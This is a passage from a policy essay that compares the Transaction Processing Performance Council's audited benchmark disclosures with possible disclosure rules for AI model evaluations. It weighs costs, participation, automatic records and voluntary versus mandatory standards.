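"Seal" here means giving the complete record to an auditor who can't publish it. The auditor then states publicly that the record exists, that it agrees with the published summary, and that the company had good reasons for withholding the rest. STREAM already allows something similar for hazardous details.

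The company could also publish a checksum of the sealed file, after adding a long random string so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing. If a dispute arose two years later, the auditor could show that nobody had changed the file.

Fewer people look at evidence when it is sealed. Ververica couldn't have found the slow event generator if only an auditor had seen Databricks' code. Companies should therefore seal only what they have to. The third premise is false as stated, because evaluators can't safely publish everything. But a disclosure rule for AI doesn't have to cover everything, and nearly all the settings that change scores the most are safe to publish.

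### What a TPC result costs

The fees for a TPC result are small compared with the cost of the system being tested. Full TPC membership costs $15,000 a year, and companies can submit results without it for a higher filing fee. In April 2025 Lenovo published a result for TPC-E, a benchmark that simulates a brokerage firm, using a system with a 78-terabyte database and a total price of $1,498,715 (TPC, 2025). Lenovo makes servers, so it presumably pays much less than a customer would, and it can reuse the equipment, but it still has to assemble and tune everything for the test.

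The delay may matter more than the money. According to Szárnyas, LDBC audits always take much longer than people expect, usually three to four months. AI hardware companies face similar obstacles with MLPerf. TPC's *Newsletter* (2025) summarises a paper by the chipmaker AMD about its year-long effort to publish competitive results, and mentions the high barrier for newcomers.

AI developers work to a faster schedule. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, with two other versions in between, so new versions came out less than three months apart on average. A four-month audit would often describe a model the company had already replaced.

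Writing the rules takes even longer. Poess (2021), in *Analysis of Benchmark Development Times in the Transaction Processing Performance Council*, found that the TPC took about two years on average to define a benchmark in its early days, but more recently has taken about eight. At the recent pace, a TPC chatbot benchmark begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would be finished in late 2030.

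The TPC is developing a benchmark for generative AI that will measure the speed and price of complete systems. It calls reproducibility a major hurdle, since small changes in the prompt, model version or hardware can make results inconsistent. To check the quality of answers, it has discussed using tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020. A standard that takes years to write can easily end up relying on tests that no longer distinguish between the best models.

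These figures are a strong reason not to copy the TPC's whole system, but a weaker reason not to disclose configurations, because most of the money and time goes on the hardware, the tuning and the audit. An AI developer that has run an evaluation has already paid for the computing, and it can save its configuration files without a new benchmark.

### Who still takes part

The TPC's result lists show how many companies accept these costs. The table counts results on six benchmarks by the date of submission.

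| Benchmark | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Sponsors or systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H (data analysis) | 11 | 11 | 4 | Mostly HPE; also Dell, Alibaba Cloud and others |
| TPC-DS (data warehouses) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, China Telecom |
| TPCx-AI (machine learning) | 5 | 2 | 2 | Dell, Lenovo, HPE, InspurCloud |
| TPCx-IoT (sensor data) | 2 | 4 | 0 | Timecho, TTA, IGinX |
| TPC-C (orders) | 1 | 2 | 1 | TTA, Alibaba Cloud |
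| TPC-E (brokerage) | 2 | 1 | 0 | Lenovo |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 9 | |

These are minimum figures. The latest lists date from August to November 2026, and results can drop off them. For example, the TPC (2025) listed two Timecho results from July 2024 that were missing from its September 2026 list.

Participation is very narrow, though it isn't collapsing. HPE accounts for 21 of the 53 results. It sponsored 20 of the 27 active TPC-H results on the TPC's list in August 2026, and 22 of the 27 ran Microsoft SQL Server. All seven TPC-E results that the TPC (2025) listed in July 2025 also used SQL Server, and Lenovo sponsored six of them. Oracle, which was at the centre of two of the TPC's best-known disputes and is still a full member, sponsored none of the 53.

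Some benchmarks still attract competition. In August 2026, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud published TPC-DS results for the same amount of data 15 days apart. The TPC (2026) lists Tencent's system as nearly five times as fast as Alibaba Cloud's, at about half the price per unit of speed.

The lists don't show why other companies stay away. Cost is one likely reason. Another may be that the pricing rules suit servers that a customer buys and keeps. Szárnyas says these rules don't work well for cloud services, the way most people buy frontier AI models. Whatever the reason, a rule that produces about 22 well-documented results a year would hardly help AI evaluation, where one public database held about 230,000 results in May 2026.

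### Checklists and automatic records

AI researchers have proposed many documentation forms, but people mostly haven't filled them in. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and found 730 separate recommendations. They write that earlier manual forms and checklists never caught on widely, take a lot of attention to complete, and lead teams to repeat the same work and produce records that can't be compared. They are promoting an automatic alternative, so they have an interest in saying this, but the gaps in the public databases and model reports fit their account.

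Software can do most of the recording. HammerDB, which the TPC has sponsored since 2018, has a small monitoring program that inspects the system at the start of each test. The developers improved it at the request of members of the TPC's open-source committee, according to HammerDB. An AI harness can do this even more easily because it sends every request itself, so it already has the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings it requested and the number of tokens used.

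Storage is cheap too. An evaluation with 500 attempts, each limited to two million tokens, can produce at most one billion tokens, or about 4 GB of text at roughly four characters per token. That fits on a cheap memory stick, while running the evaluation would cost up to $2,000 at the $2 per million tokens assumed earlier. The main expense is having staff check the records for private data and dangerous material before publication. A company can avoid most of that expense by publishing the settings first and the full records later, or by giving the records to an auditor.

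Automatic records are incomplete, however. Reuel and colleagues collect only what is likely to appear in published material. They leave out decisions such as pilot runs and commitments made before the test, because asking people to supply these by hand would bring back the old problem. But these decisions are where a company can most easily mislead readers. For example, a company could do ten runs and publish one, and even a perfect record of that run wouldn't reveal the other nine.

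The harness could also send a run number and a checksum of the configuration to a public register whenever a run starts. If the company later published run 10, readers could ask what happened to runs 1 to 9. Some would be failed trials of the harness, and the company could say so. A dishonest company could still switch the feature off, so the register would work best for runs on servers that somebody else controls.

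### Who would check the scores

To the extent that the TPC's system works, it does so because other people want to check a sponsor's claims. Szárnyas says companies join the LDBC for reasons that include having a say in its benchmark discussions and meeting other members. Some also join to stop competitors from changing a specification in ways that would hurt them. Customers add to the pressure because, according to Szárnyas, LDBC audit results appear in requests for proposals, the documents in which a buyer invites suppliers to bid. AMD has found its MLPerf results useful for such requests.

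The table shows who has each job under the TPC's rules and who might do it for frontier models.

| Job | TPC results | AI capability scores | AI tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the result | A vendor that wants a high score | A developer that wants a high score | A developer that usually benefits from a low one |
| Asking for results | Buyers | Buyers, who can also test the model themselves | Mainly governments and researchers |
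| Checking before publication | Auditor or board | Usually nobody outside the company | Outside evaluators, usually by invitation |
| Challenging afterwards | Other TPC members | Competitors and independent testers, with no common procedure | Few people have enough access |
| Imposing penalties | The TPC | Leaderboards can remove a model | Regulators, under the few laws that apply |

Much of this is already in place for capability scores. Developers have strong reason to expose a competitor's inflated coding score, and organisations such as Epoch AI and ARC Prize run their own tests. But buyers have less reason to demand disclosure than database customers do. A bank can't easily borrow a $1.5 million system for a trial, but it can test a new model on its own code the day it comes out, which takes an afternoon and a few dollars.

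Tests for dangerous abilities are very different. The people a biological attack would harm are mostly not the developer's customers, so they can't refuse to buy a badly tested model. Competitors could gain from showing that a model is more dangerous than its maker reported, but they can't test an unreleased version or one without refusal training. They might also hesitate to dispute a rival's report because doing so would bring the same scrutiny on themselves. Developers write reporting guidelines together through the Frontier Model Forum, much as vendors write the TPC's rules together, but the Forum's tiers don't give members the right to challenge each other's reports.

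Governments, which buy a lot of software, could fill part of the gap by refusing to buy access to a model unless its developer supplied complete evaluation records. Developers would then have a commercial reason to comply, as TPC sponsors do.

### The case for a lighter standard

A rule that covers most results imperfectly may do more good than one that covers a few results thoroughly. An example from the database industry is ClickBench, a benchmark for data-analysis systems that the company ClickHouse designed and maintains. A tester downloads the code, runs one script, and submits the result to a public code repository. A fast system finishes the run in under 20 minutes. Szárnyas counts more than 75 systems and data-processing libraries on ClickBench, in over 125 configurations.

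The LDBC's experience supports the same conclusion. It began with a €3.5 million EU project, and its later funding has been a small fraction of that. Several members have told it to focus less on benchmarks and more on datasets and data generators. After years of running strict audits, Szárnyas now favours benchmarks that a vendor can implement in a few days, with a leaderboard, approximate prices and perhaps an optional auditing service.

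A disclosure rule for AI evaluations could require a short machine-readable record with every published score. The record would list the model snapshot, harness, prompts, sampling settings, budget, number of attempts and number of runs. Evaluators would have to write "unknown" for any item they didn't know. Most could produce the record automatically. A small university group could comply as easily as OpenAI, and the rules could change as quickly as the tests.

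Strict rules could also reduce disclosure. If publishing a score required a four-month audit, a developer might stop publishing the score, and readers would lose a result they could at least have questioned.

ClickBench also shows the weaknesses of a light standard. One of the competitors controls the benchmark, and nobody audits it independently. Its results are for the latest version of each system, so an outsider trying to repeat an old result may first have to find out which version the tester used. These weaknesses are tolerable in a free comparison of databases that anyone can rerun in an afternoon.

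### The case for a mandatory standard

Voluntary rules work best on companies that have little to hide, and even well-meaning companies neglect them. The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers on 18 March 2025, recommending that reports on biological benchmarks include one example question, redacted if necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had founded the Forum with Microsoft. Reed and colleagues examined the three companies' reports from that spring, and none included an example question. The tiers were new and preliminary, and some of the work on those reports may already have been finished, but few disclosures would take less effort than one redacted question.

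When disclosure is voluntary, a company that discloses more than its competitors can also put itself at a disadvantage, because they can copy its harness while keeping their own secret. The TPC solves this by requiring every sponsor to disclose, so each company reveals its tuning but can see everyone else's. A rule that applied to every AI company could do the same for AI evaluations.

The argument is strongest for tests of dangerous abilities. The developer runs the test, decides how hard to try to elicit the ability, interprets the score and then uses it to justify releasing a product. There is no disappointed buyer, and usually no competitor has enough access to object. The TPC can leave much of the checking to parties acting in their own interest, but most of that incentive is missing here, so a legal duty would have to replace it.

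Such a duty needn't delay a release by months. A developer could hand over its complete records on the day of release, publish the harmless settings and let the auditor finish later. If the auditor then found that the developer had used a tiny token budget, the developer would have to repeat the test and could face restrictions on the model in the meantime. For a model with open weights, the audit would have to come before release, because nobody can recall the files afterward.

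The duty also needn't apply to everyone. A university group that reports a mathematics score can't cause much harm by omitting the sampling temperature, and a customer can quickly find out whether a coding model is worse than advertised. But if a developer wrongly concludes that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon, other people may find out only when somebody uses the model to make one.
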